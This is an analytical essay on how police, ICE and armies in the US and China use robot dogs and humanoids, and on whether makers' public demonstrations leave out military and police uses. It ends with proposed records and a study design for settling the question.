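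Repression here means using state power to punish or frighten people for who they are or for something they have a right to do. Those rights can't depend only on local law, because a government could then justify punishing protesters by outlawing protest. Whether a robot's use is repressive therefore depends on whom the agency targets and why. Rules and remedies affect whether anyone can prevent or redress repressive use. An agency without them may not be repressing anyone, but outsiders have only its word for that.

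Repression is only one kind of coercive use. Police who force a gunman out of a house are coercing him, but this is not repression, because they are not punishing him for anything he had a right to do.

Police and border agencies have already put walking robots to some uses. Other uses appear only in their plans or budgets, and others only in critics' warnings, such as Patrick Eddington's example of agents cornering migrants with robot dogs.

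### What American police have done with robot dogs

By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot. Boston Dynamics gave this figure to Bloomberg, as Kelly (2025) reported in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*. It counts the teams that have the robot, not how often they use it. Houston had three robots and Las Vegas had one. *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, an earlier brief from CJTTEC, a centre funded by the US Justice Department, identified only a handful of American agencies with robot dogs and attributed this to the high cost.

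The best-documented incident took place in St. Petersburg, Florida, in October 2022. A man who had kidnapped his son crashed his car under a highway overpass and barricaded himself inside with the child. Police snipers couldn't see into the car, and a drone had trouble with its satellite connection, so the SWAT team sent Spot to the car. Its camera sent back live video of the man and the boy. Detective Daniel Hager said the team could then confirm that the man had no firearm. The team told the rescuers this and where the two were sitting, and the rescuers recovered the child safely. Hager said he could not guarantee that the rescue would have gone as well without the robot.

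This use easily passes the test. The police sent the robot to one man during a kidnapping, and eight months earlier the department had ordered that only trained SWAT staff could operate its robots. A defence lawyer could presumably have asked for the video. The account comes from the department that made the rescue, and police forces are more likely to publicise a success than a failure. The case is also weak evidence for the value of legs, since a wheeled robot with a good camera could probably have reached a car under a road bridge.

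In Hyannis, Massachusetts, in 2024, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. State police cornered him with Spot, then used tear gas and arrested him. Trooper John Ragosa, who operated the robot, told Kelly that the suspect was "stunned" and wondered what the dog was. Given what the man was doing, this was not repression, but the robot helped partly by startling him, and it would have the same effect on someone who had done nothing. Boston Dynamics' contract forbids intentionally using Spot to intimidate people.

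Honolulu's police sent a Spot to interact with homeless people, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026). Of the documented American cases, this one comes closest to failing the test, because the people were not suspected of violence. Much depends on whether the robot offered health checks that people could refuse, which would be a service, or told them to move on, which would be policing poverty.

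Other documented uses are less contentious. Massachusetts police used Spot to help assess a chemical accident at a middle school. 6abc's *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026) describes a 2023 police video from Los Angeles in which a robot dog examines a crime scene for guns and explosives. Seattle police presented their four-legged robot in November 2026 as a tool for the arson and bomb squad, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026).

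Police forces have often paid for walking robots with money from outside their ordinary budgets. A family foundation paid the $226,000 for St. Petersburg's Spot and its accessories, a police foundation paid for the one in Los Angeles, and state grants covered most of the cost of the two in Massachusetts, at about $250,000 each. A federal emergency-management grant paid for Seattle's $360,000 robot, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). A city council that doesn't have to fund a robot has less reason to ask what it is for. Seattle's council did vote on the grant, in April 2026, and the police already plan to get a second robot.

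### New York drops its robot dog and buys two more

New York's police gave up Spot in 2021, after residents objected to seeing it in a public housing project. Critics also objected to its cost while the city's budget was tight, and to its place in wider police surveillance. The department bought two Spots in early 2023. CJTTEC reports that the department paid with asset forfeiture funds, which come from property seized in connection with crime.

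Public pressure ended the contract faster than a lawsuit would have, but the protesters did not win a ban, so the department could buy the robot again once the anger had faded. Using forfeiture money partly addressed the complaint about the budget but did nothing to address the one about surveillance.

The officers who took the robot to the housing project were responding to a particular incident, and the other residents were bystanders, so that single visit isn't evidence of repression. If police sent the robot mainly into public housing while similar incidents elsewhere got ordinary patrols, residents would have a much stronger case that the city was treating them as suspects because of where they lived. Opponents of the Los Angeles purchase made a similar argument about minority neighbourhoods. A few viral videos can't confirm or refute such claims, but a full list of deployments by address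 could.

### Dallas, San Francisco and lethal force

In July 2016 a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and wounded several other people. After negotiations failed, police sent in a wheeled robot carrying explosives and set them off by remote control, killing the sniper. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*, describe this as the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot. A person made the decision, and the task did not require a legged robot.

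The man Dallas police killed with a robot had just committed mass murder and was still dangerous, so the killing wasn't repression. Whether it was necessary is a harder question. Police may normally use deadly force only against an immediate threat, and a robot takes officers out of the line of fire. If nobody else is in danger either, the police can wait, which weakens the usual justification. Defenders of the police can reply that a man with a rifle in a city centre threatens anyone he can see, and that waiting gives him more chances to shoot.

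San Francisco had to decide in advance how its police could use robots because Assembly Bill 481, a California law, requires police to list their military-grade equipment and seek approval for how they will use it. On 29 November 2022, the city's supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots armed with explosives only when lives were at stake and no alternative remained. An outcry followed, and CJTTEC reports that the board rejected the policy before the end of the year.

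The law had more effect here than any manufacturer's promise. It forced the police to ask publicly for a power that another department might have assumed it already had, and it gave opponents a specific proposal to vote down. But when Har and Lauer wrote, only San Francisco and Oakland had publicly discussed robots as part of that process.

It is also uncertain how likely police are to arm robots. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that departments don't buy everything companies offer them, and had turned down specialised mines for ending sieges. CJTTEC knew of no American police force that had put a weapon on a robot dog, so this use is still only feared in the United States. However, Dallas police showed that a force will improvise if it is desperate enough. A state bill in Rhode Island would have limited police robots to explosives incidents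 and breaching barricades, but it did not pass.

### Raids

Several agencies have said that they want to send robot dogs into homes during raids. St. Petersburg's police chose search warrants and drug raids as uses for Spot before they bought it. The Department of Homeland Security showed a robot dog called NEO at a border security trade fair in 2024 and planned to use it in raids, according to *Department of Homeland Security to use robot dogs in raids* (Morris, 2024). The ATF, the federal bureau that polices firearms and explosives, issued a contract notice inviting proposals for legged robots that its response teams can use to carry out "high-risk warrants".

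Robots could make some raids less violent. In a no-knock raid, officers break in without announcing themselves, and people inside may reach for a gun because they think they are being burgled. In 2022 the National Tactical Officers Association, which represents SWAT officers, opposed no-knock search warrants in many cases. CJTTEC expects the association's position to increase police interest in robots. Officers could announce themselves, stay outside and send in a robot to look around first.

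That benefit depends on officers waiting. Police who find raids safer may also carry out more of them, including for minor offences. Police should be able to show which happened by comparing the number of raids, and the number that ended in gunfire, before and after they bought the robot.

Boston Dynamics' terms leave it unclear whether police may use Spot to search homes. The company can end a buyer's software licence over "unstructured use" of the robot in the home, a phrase the contract doesn't define. Searching a suspect's flat seems to fit that description, but the company presumably reads it more narrowly, since it promotes its work with SWAT teams, which often operate in homes.

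### What ICE bought

On 27 August 2026, ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, published a forecast that it would spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot robots. The forecast ruled out competitive bidding and listed the place of performance as Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, without explaining why. A day later, ICE posted a market-research notice with draft specifications for robot dogs in general. *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that the notice did not guarantee that the government would buy any.

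On 25 September ICE ordered $1,304,296 worth of robots and accessories from RADeCO, a Connecticut company that distributes Boston Dynamics' products. Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*, found the contract record. ICE used a rule that lets an agency buy from one company if no other can meet its needs, and RADeCO made the only offer. The robots are a version of Spot called Cerberus, with extra cameras, long-range radio and software for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The order ran until 24 November.

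According to Wriston and Chapin, the record does not include the number of robots. The Next Web had estimated from Spot's list price of about $75,000 that ICE's budget would cover a number in the low tens. Police forces have paid far more for a fully equipped Spot, from $226,000 in St. Petersburg to $360,000 in Seattle. At those prices, $1.3 million buys three to five robots, enough for a few specialist teams but far too few for everyday immigration arrests across the country.

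ICE has described several purposes:

- The forecast mentions inspection and hazard assessment in dangerous or confined places. Possible tasks include detecting gas, inspecting unexploded bombs and exploring underground spaces.
- Terpstra (2026), in *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*, gives tunnels at the south-western border as an example of the places ICE wants to search.
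- An ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency makes sure its officers have the tools to "safely arrest and remove criminal illegal aliens".

Searching a smuggling tunnel and arresting people are very different tasks. ICE's investigators handle tunnels and drug laboratories, so the hazard-detection equipment makes some sense. But Wriston and Chapin point out that other agencies have mainly been responsible for detecting nuclear material, and that ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs placed the order. That office would be an odd buyer if the robots were only for detecting gas. ICE did not immediately answer their questions about the order.

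In October the research arm of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, had first responders assess the same model in El Paso, Texas. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026), which carries the department's account, reports that the assessment also covered portable radio networks for places with poor reception. As examples of the need, the programme manager cited bomb technicians who would otherwise have to walk up to a hazard and tactical teams deep inside a building. The account does not describe any operation against people.

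### Boston Dynamics' answer and the critics' case

Asked about the sale, Boston Dynamics listed typical uses of Spot, such as search and rescue and inspecting suspicious packages, and noted that it forbids anyone to arm the robot. That ban addresses worries about guns, but most of the critics had other concerns.

Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, said the last thing ICE needed was "a camera-equipped canine that can open doors". Privacy advocates asked how long ICE would keep the robots' recordings and whether it would add facial recognition. The critics' case depends more on the agency than on the robot, because they infer from ICE's record that it will use any new tool aggressively. In January 2026 Renee Good and Alex Pretti died during ICE operations in Minneapolis, and agents reportedly entered homes without a warrant, according to Senator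 Markey's office (2026). The Next Web reports that ICE awarded a $16.7 million contract for 6,000 pairs of electric-shock gloves in the same week as the robot forecast.

The record so far consists of a purchase and a test, and nobody has reported ICE using one of these robots in an arrest. The agency's own statement suggests it may use them to support arrests. Critics fear it will use them against migrants and protesters, but there is less evidence for that.

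A scouting robot could save the most lives in an aggressive agency, if officers there often shoot because they misjudge threats. But the robot can only help officers who want to avoid force. It won't stop officers from entering without a warrant or using force on somebody they can see is unarmed, and it may help them find that person sooner.

ICE gets a mixed result on the four questions. Many of the people it arrests are suspected of being in the country unlawfully, which is often a civil violation, not a crime. The agency also investigates smuggling and drug gangs. Using robots in smuggling tunnels would raise few objections, but sending them into family homes over a civil violation would be hard to justify as protection from danger unless officers had a specific reason to expect violence.

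Remedies are slow. In February 2026, members of Congress asked Homeland Security's inspector general to speed up an existing investigation into ICE agents' use of force. An inspector general would probably give low priority to the case of someone whom a robot frightened but didn't injure.

### Has ICE published a policy?

ICE has no publicly known policy on using robot dogs. Boston Dynamics' contract requires American law enforcement users to publish one before their first Spot robot arrives. ICE's order ended on 24 November, so the robots have probably arrived, though ICE has not announced a delivery.

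ICE may have written a policy without drawing attention to it. Or the requirement to publish one may not bind ICE, because ICE bought from a distributor and not from Boston Dynamics itself. CJTTEC writes that the company has a written contract with each agency that uses Spot, and that these contracts ban weapons. If so, a similar contract with ICE could include the duty to publish. The duty may also apply without anyone having enforced it. Boston Dynamics could clear this up by stating whether ICE has agreed to its terms and where the public can read the policy.

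ICE told FedScoop that its technology is consistent with "all applicable law enforcement policies and standards". Residents can't tell from this general assurance whether agents may send a robot through the front door, and nobody outside the agency can check a particular use against a rule until ICE publishes more.

### China and other countries

The evidence from outside the United States is thinner, and much of it shows only that a police force owns a robot. The Next Web reports that robot traffic police went on the streets in China in late summer 2026 and "can do almost everything except stop you". The report does not describe how they move, so they may not be walking robots. Directing traffic without the power to stop drivers is among the mildest forms of police work. The Chinese humanoids that checked identities and patrolled bases in a 2025 competition were part of a military event,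 so they are not evidence of police use.

CBS News reported that a Spot robot worked in a public park in Singapore as part of a pilot around the time the model went on sale in 2020. The robot addressed everyone in the park, so, like the Honolulu robot, it affected people who were not suspected of anything, though a reminder about park rules is much less intrusive than a search.

| Place | What is documented | Evidence |
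|---|---|---|
| China | robot traffic police on the streets, possibly not legged | The Next Web |
| Singapore | a Spot pilot in a public park | CBS News |
| Western Australia | a police robot dog in the force's colours | CJTTEC |
| Italy | national police among Spot's users | Boston Dynamics, to Kelly |
| Canada | some bomb squads and SWAT teams use Spot | Boston Dynamics, to Kelly |

None of this documents repression, but it is also weak evidence that repression isn't happening. Journalists know about ICE's robots because a federal database listed the plan and a contract record gave the price. San Francisco's supervisors voted in public because a state law required it. A government that doesn't publish its purchases or policies will look better on a list like this than one that does. The American record is long partly because of American disclosure rules, and the single line on China isn't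 evidence of restraint.

Robot dogs also guard places. FedScoop published a photograph of a US Secret Service robot dog patrolling the grounds of Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida resort, in November 2024. Four more looked for security threats at two World Cup sites in the summer of 2026. Boston Dynamics said those four had no facial recognition. Unlike a robot used in a siege, a robot on guard films everyone who passes, so the most important rules are about how long the operator keeps the recordings and who can search them.

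### Records that would settle the argument

An agency that uses its robots only to keep people safe could show this without revealing its tactics. It would need to publish, or let an independent body inspect, the following:

- **A policy with a list of forbidden uses.** Los Angeles police named the situations in which they would use their robot dog, including active shooters, hostage situations and search and rescue. St. Petersburg's order also states what its robots may not do. A policy that only describes permitted uses leaves officers to guess about protests, evictions and immigration checks.
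- **An entry for every deployment.** It should give the time, the neighbourhood, the suspected offence, the warrant if there was one, and the officer who approved it.
- **The outcome.** The entry should record whether police found the person they were looking for, who else was there, and whether anyone used force afterwards.
- **Requests that supervisors refused.** If a supervisor has never refused one in three years, either officers are very careful or approval is a formality.
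- **Control and video records.** These show who was steering, what the robot filmed, how long the agency kept the footage and whether any software searched it for faces.

A change in the mix of tasks would be the clearest warning. Suppose a city's robot dog goes out 20 times in its first year, 18 times for suspicious packages and twice for sieges. In its third year it goes out 80 times, 20 for packages and 60 for search warrants. Three-quarters of its work is now in people's homes. If the policy allows "high-risk" warrants and the police decide which warrants are high-risk, they might never have broken it, and the shift would be visible only in the log.

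CJTTEC reports that some agencies have published their policies and an annual account of how they used the robot. By early 2022, more than 20 American jurisdictions also had laws requiring police to tell the public about surveillance technology and invite comment before acquiring it. These laws are the closest thing to a general rule on police robots, but they are local, and the California law covers only that state's agencies. ICE is a federal agency, so Congress would have to impose a similar requirement on it. In the summer of 2026, Congress gave ICE more than three times its annual funding, NHPR reports. Congress could make future funding depend on ICE publishing a policy and a yearly log.

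Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Kelly that the public can't rely on a company's goodwill and wants state and ideally federal laws. She also dislikes the word "dog" because it makes police equipment sound like a pet. Ryan Calo, a specialist in robot law at the University of Washington, supports using robots in situations that police have "specified in writing in advance", but warns that overuse would make police seem less human to the public. The two proposals complement each other, since written limits are of little use if nobody outside the police can check whether officers followed them.

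Officers write the deployment logs themselves, so an inspector needs something to compare them with, and the robot's data could help. Boston Dynamics' contract lets the company access performance data from its robots and use it indefinitely for repairs and improvements, so copies of some records may exist outside the police. But the company must keep its customers' information confidential and has no duty to look for misuse. ICE's version of Spot can also send its hazard readings to an app that officers use to share maps and locations. If the agency keeps that data, an inspector could check whether ICE used the robot around tunnels and toxic gas, the hazards it was bought for.

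## What public demonstrations show and leave out

Residents can learn from a deployment log what a robot did after the police bought it, but most people see walking robots before then, in videos, contests and trade fairs. The argument about consent depends on what makers and governments tell them there. One of its premises is that makers, funders and agencies know of military and police uses and leave them out. Some demonstrations fit that premise and others plainly contradict it, so each one needs to be checked separately.

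### What counts as leaving out a use

A demonstration leaves out a military or coercive use if all four of these conditions hold:

- The maker or government presents uses, by telling the audience what the robot is for or who buys it.
- An army, police force or border agency has used, ordered or paid to develop that robot for such a purpose, or the maker has a documented plan to offer it for one.
- The maker or the sponsor of the showing knew this at the time.
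- The audience did not hear about it, either at the showing or from the material that came with it.

Most viral videos pass this test because they show a robot doing something like a backflip without presenting a use for it. A demonstration also doesn't fail just because the robot could carry a rifle or because an army funded earlier models. Boston Dynamics' launch of the new Atlas as a factory worker passes because, although DARPA funded earlier versions, there is no public sign of a military customer for this one.

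A maker could also pass this test by showing only dances, so a fair judgement has to cover everything it showed over a year or two. A demonstration can fail without any intent to mislead, since nobody expects a two-minute film to mention every customer. Failure means that the audience got an incomplete picture, and showing that anyone intended this takes further evidence.

### The Beijing Games

The second World Humanoid Robot Games ran in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports 666 teams and 2,056 robots from 16 countries. Robots sprinted, fought each other and played table tennis against an Olympic champion.

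Robots also competed in nine work settings, which Xinhua's *探营“冰丝带”* (2026) lists as household cleaning, hotel service, industrial production, emergency rescue, libraries, shops, offices, park inspection and vehicle charging. None involves soldiers or police. In the charging event, robots had 30 minutes to charge three cars and put the connectors back, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). In China Central Television's *机器人运动会不只是科技秀* (2026), the commentator Liu Xingliang said the commercial value of humanoids lay in factories, warehouses and homes.

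Two days after the Games closed, the PLA's official newspaper called on researchers to move robot technology faster from laboratories to military training grounds, as Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters. The timing doesn't show that the Games had a military purpose, because the newspaper could have drawn a lesson from them that the organisers never intended. The call for faster transfer also suggests that the transfer had been slow.

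Whether the Games left anything out depends on what the organisers and the robots' makers knew, and there is no public evidence that they knew of a military customer for any robot in the contest. Parts of the Chinese state did know that the army wanted humanoids, because the PLA had been publishing notices about them since May 2025. But if the whole state counts as one sponsor, any American fair with a federal grant also leaves out whatever the Pentagon is doing. China Securities Journal's *人形机器人赛场“淬炼” 推动应用场景落地* (2026) reports that the centre that built Tiangong Ultra, which ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, named long-distance inspection, logistics and rescue as future uses. If the centre turned out to have a PLA contract, that list would have left out a known use.

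State coverage of a trade fair in the same week is a clearer case. The World Robot Conference opened in Beijing on 19 August. Xinhua's English overview describes robots there that fold clothes, make breakfast and pack orders, and it mentions no military or police robot. Yet the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker, exhibited a humanoid that it is developing to load missiles onto planes. Global Times' *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026) had described it three days before the overview appeared. Someone who read only the overview would have learned only about civilian robots, but the government was probably not trying to hide the military one, since Global Times is also state media and covered it in English.

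### The ministry's list of uses

In June 2026, China's industry ministry and the commission that oversees the central government's companies launched a programme to put humanoids to real work. It covers ten provinces and cities as well as the state companies. Its targets are more than 100 high-value applications and 10,000 robots by the end of the year (Tian, 2026, *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry*). A robotics researcher at the phone maker Vivo told Tian that the aim was to move the industry away from "a demonstration-driven logic".

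The ministry's explanation, *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026), divides the work into manufacturing, services and *tezhong zuoye*. The Chinese term literally means "special operations", which suggests commandos to English readers, but Chinese officials use it for specialised or hazardous jobs. The ministry's list of fields fits that meaning: production, testing, repair, warehousing, catering and shops, medical and elderly care, workplace safety, emergency rescue and disaster prevention.

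The list also appears in the Shanghai government's application form, where it covers robot dogs as well as humanoids. The planning form attached to the notice gives a worked example from a battery factory, where workers risk electric arcs when they plug in high-voltage test connectors by hand. In the example, a humanoid would take over this task and succeed at least 99 per cent of the time.

The list does not mention military or police work, but the ministry ends it with a word meaning "and other", so it is open-ended. In the same month, the PLA budgeted about $300,000 for recordings to train humanoids. The commission may not have known of that purchase, but it probably knew of military work on humanoids because it oversees AVIC, which had been developing its missile-loading robot since 2024.

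So the condition about knowledge probably holds, but it is unclear whether the ministry was presenting uses. It was telling officials which projects the programme would support, and did not claim to describe everything humanoids are for. Similarly, an agriculture ministry that pays for crop-spraying drones isn't hiding anything if it doesn't mention the air force's drones.

Officials may also have thought the army's orders too small to matter. Ten thousand robots at the Unitree G1's starting price of $13,500 would cost $135 million, 450 times the PLA's budget for its recordings. The army may have bought much more than its public notices show.

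The list would be misleading if the programme also paid for military or police projects under "other" fields, or if an arms maker used it to train robots meant for the army. Central state companies can take part, and several of them make weapons. The provinces and companies had to submit plans by the end of June and progress reports by the end of November. Outsiders could check for such uses if the ministry published each user's name and the task its robots do.

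### A fair in Washington

On 2 July 2026 a photographer photographed Scout, a Boston Dynamics robot dog, during a demonstration at the Lincoln Memorial as part of the Great American State Fair. WSB-TV later used the picture to illustrate *ICE plans to spend $2 million on robot dogs*. ICE published its purchasing plan eight weeks after the picture was taken.

There is no evidence that Boston Dynamics knew of ICE's plan in July, so the two dates don't show that the company was hiding a customer. But it knew that police used Spot, because it had been selling to them for years. If the display presented the robot's uses and left out the police, it failed the test whether or not the company had ever spoken to ICE.

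What visitors learned about those uses is unclear. If the robot only trotted about and posed for pictures, the fair did not present any use for it. If a sign described only factory inspections and earthquake rescues, it left out policing. A photograph of any sign would settle the question. The company sells a Spot kit for public agencies and has talked to reporters about its work with SWAT teams, so even a sign that omitted policing would be poor evidence of secrecy.

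### Unitree's "civilian" robots

Unitree comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It calls its products civilian. Martina found that its founder's 2016 thesis listed defence as a possible use, but a word in a student's thesis is fairly weak evidence of a plan to sell to an army.

Television footage is better evidence of what Unitree knew. Once Chinese state television had shown Unitree's robot dogs with troops, the company must have known that soldiers had them. When it later called its products civilian without mentioning the soldiers, it left out a military use it knew about.

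Unitree could reply that "civilian" describes the purpose for which it sells a robot, not everything buyers do with it, just as a company can call its pickup trucks civilian even though some armies drive them. This defence is reasonable for the G1, because Reuters could not establish which humanoids, if any, the PLA had bought. It is less convincing for the robot dogs, which national television has shown with a weapon.

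Global Times also called Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot "civilian robot makers" in its report on military robots at the conference, before turning to the companies exploring security and military work. The report does not mention that Chinese troops had already appeared on television with Unitree's robots.

Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai on the day the conference opened. As a listed company, Unitree has to publish regular reports, which may eventually contain more information about its customers than its product pages do.

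### Showings that put force on display

Other makers and governments deliberately show military and police uses. The Star's *Dogs of war* describes an August 2025 Chinese state television report on armed four-legged "wolf" robots, which the broadcaster said could replace soldiers in dangerous conditions. Martina adds that Chinese coverage of mock beach landings that October also included robot wolves. The US Army used the word "militarizes" in the headline of Hepburn's announcement of its humanoid contest. The Beijing conference provided several more examples.

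| Showing | Use on display |
|---|---|
| Chinese state television, August 2025 | armed robot wolves attacking in place of soldiers |
| US Army contest announcement, September 2025 | humanoids working alongside soldiers |
| PLA video, December 2025 | humanoids and robot dogs overwhelming Taiwan's defences |
| AVIC's stand, August 2026 | a humanoid that loads missiles and flies old aircraft |
| Nexwise's stand, August 2026 | a robot dog that fires a net over a suspect |
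| AiMOGA's stand, August 2026 | robots in traffic-police uniform at work |

The PLA's Eastern Theatre Command, which would lead an attack on Taiwan, used AI to make a video that Asharq Al-Awsat describes as a montage of a hypothetical war. The video showed more than the army is known to have. If the command wanted to frighten people in Taiwan, it had a reason to exaggerate.

AVIC's humanoid is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 80 kilograms. Staff told Global Times that two or three of the robots could load a missile, a job that normally takes four to six workers. That is hard to believe of the present machine, because AVIC says each robot can handle up to 15 kilograms. Three could therefore lift 45, while a Sidewinder, one of the lighter fighter-aircraft missiles, weighs about 85. Either the robots would need a hoist or a trolley, or AVIC was describing a stronger successor. The company also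 said the robot had flown an aircraft in simulation, and that seating a legless version in an old plane would cost a tenth as much as converting the plane for unmanned flight.

Nexwise, a Chinese robot company, publicly demonstrated a robot dog that fires nets and recommended it for schools, hospitals, banks and police work. Under the company's plan, the robot identifies a person, someone fires the net by remote control, and guards deal with the person on the spot. Staff said their launcher was quieter than existing ones and less likely to cause panic. The company showed this coercive use openly, but the Global Times report included its safety claims and nothing on what happens when the robot identifies the wrong person.

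AiMOGA, which the carmaker Chery backs, showed live video from Chinese cities on a wall of more than 30 screens, according to Global Times' *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026). The company has traffic-police robots on duty in 31 cities, where they direct traffic, spot riders without helmets and warn drivers who park illegally. The article does not say whether the robots walk or roll. When foreign journalists asked whether Chinese robots could only sing and dance, Zhang Guibing, who runs AiMOGA, presented the police robots as proof that they could do useful work.

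Foundation also advertises its military purpose, and here the problem is exaggeration. At the end of October 2026, China Youth Daily's *人形机器人上战场* (2026) repeated the disputed claim that two of Foundation's Phantoms had gone to the Ukrainian battlefield, and called them the first humanoids to serve in a real war. The article presented the company's publicity as fact about the American armed forces.

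### Who was steering

Makers can also leave the robot's operator out of a demonstration. This matters because the main disputes over armed robots are about which decisions a person makes. An audience that mistakes a remotely operated robot for an autonomous one will think such robots are closer to fighting without human control than they are.

The organisers of the Beijing events were fairly open about remote control. They accepted both self-navigating and remotely controlled robots in the April 2026 half-marathon and multiplied the remotely controlled robots' times by 1.2, according to Global Times' *以竞赛带动创新，从实验走向实战！* (2026). The winner, a self-navigating robot from the phone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. A remotely controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to tie.

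At the Games, organisers required full autonomy in the athletic contests, Xinhua reports. But teams did most of the new events for robot hands by remote operation, Fang Hainan told China Securities Journal. Fang is the marketing chief of a company whose hands more than ten teams used. The events included building with blocks, weighing powder and picking up beans with tweezers.

Xinhua's website carried that remark on 24 August. The same day, Xinhua's English overview reported that many events ran "fully autonomously, with no remote controls". This is accurate but omits the remotely operated events, so foreign readers got a more impressive account than Chinese investors did. Because both statements were public, selective promotion is again a better description than a cover-up.

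Every robot at the Games had its own network identity and stayed connected to a central platform, with a delay of under 30 milliseconds. Spectators could not tell from the stands whether a robot was only sending data back to its team or was being steered by an operator. Company videos have no rules or referees, and MERICS has warned that many of the robots in them are following a script or a person. A caption that names the mode of control would fix this at no cost. If a video has no such caption, viewers cannot infer how the robot was controlled.

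### Why war is missing where it is missing

A company may leave military or police uses out of a public demonstration to conceal them. It may also leave them out because it does not do that work, because its audience is interested in something else, or because those uses do not exist yet.

Armies are studying and testing humanoids, but no army is known to use one for a regular job in the field. A maker of warehouse humanoids that says nothing about war may therefore have nothing to report. That would not explain the same silence from a maker of robot dogs, which police forces and armies have used for years.

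Differences between firms explain much of what was shown at the Beijing conference. AVIC, the arms maker Norinco and a state electronics institute showed military or security robots, while UBTech showed sorting and factory work. Exhibitors were not obliged to describe each other's products. But robots from civilian firms can also be put to military use, because an army can buy and adapt them, as the Chinese and American militaries both did with Unitree's.

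Audience matters most for a company that sells to both industry and police. Boston Dynamics has good commercial reasons to talk to factory managers about inspection and to police chiefs about sieges. It is harder to see this tailoring as innocent when the audience is the general public, because the people at a fair may include some the police will later use the robot on. They have more reason than a factory manager to hear about police use.

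To establish concealment, a critic would need to show that somebody knew of a use, had an occasion to mention it and chose not to. The China Youth Daily article comes close to meeting that test. It discusses humanoids in war at length and asks whether leaders would start wars more casually if fewer soldiers died in them. It covers American robots at length and adds that France and India are exploring military humanoids, but it never mentions China's. By then the PLA had published its Taiwan video and AVIC had shown its robot to the public.

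The article most likely leaves out facts about the PLA because Chinese commentators often use foreign armies to discuss subjects that are delicate at home. It is also commentary, not a demonstration, and its readers could have found the missing facts in other state media. The omission is therefore better evidence of reticence about the PLA than of secrecy.

The evidence so far suggests that demonstrations of humanoids leave things out mostly because the robots have no real uses and because different firms do different parts of the work. Unitree's robot dogs are the main exception. Unitree may be staying silent to hide something, but it would also stay silent if it feared embarrassing the PLA or alarming customers abroad.

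### A study that would settle it

All the cases so far share a weakness, which is that somebody picked them because they were interesting. A proper study would fix its sample before looking at any results, and could go like this:

1. Choose about a dozen models, including robot dogs and humanoids from several countries, and collect every public showing of them by a maker or government over two years. Videos are easy to archive. Trade fairs need somebody to photograph the signs and keep the leaflets.
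2. Have a separate team list each model's uses from contracts, tenders, news footage and police logs, with the date by which the maker must have known of each. This team should not see the showings, so that they cannot influence what it counts as a use.
3. Have two people independently record which uses each showing presents, who the audience was, and whether the maker disclosed how a person or program controlled the robot. If the two often disagree, the categories are too vague.
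4. Compare military and police uses with civilian uses that have a similar number of customers.

The comparison matters because every demonstration leaves most things out. Suppose 100 demonstrations of a robot dog each present at least one use, 20 of them mention the police, and the robot has as many customers in mining as in policing. If only 15 demonstrations mention mines, then nobody is singling out police work for omission. If 60 mention mines, police work appears a third as often as mining despite having as many customers, and the maker should explain the difference.

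A count of this kind measures omissions but can't reveal the motive for them. Many of the agencies that buy Spot are public bodies, so journalists could look for evidence of motive by using freedom of information laws to request the communications strategies that Boston Dynamics requires these agencies to prepare. A plan that told officers to talk about bomb disposal and avoid the subject of search warrants would be direct evidence of concealment, while a plan that covered both would be evidence against it.

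Researchers could also test whether the omission affects public opinion. They could show one group a maker's video and another group the same video with a sentence about the maker's police and military customers, then ask both groups whether their city should buy the robot. If the answers barely differed, the missing facts would matter less to consent than campaigners suppose. If support were much lower in the second group, people would need those facts before deciding.
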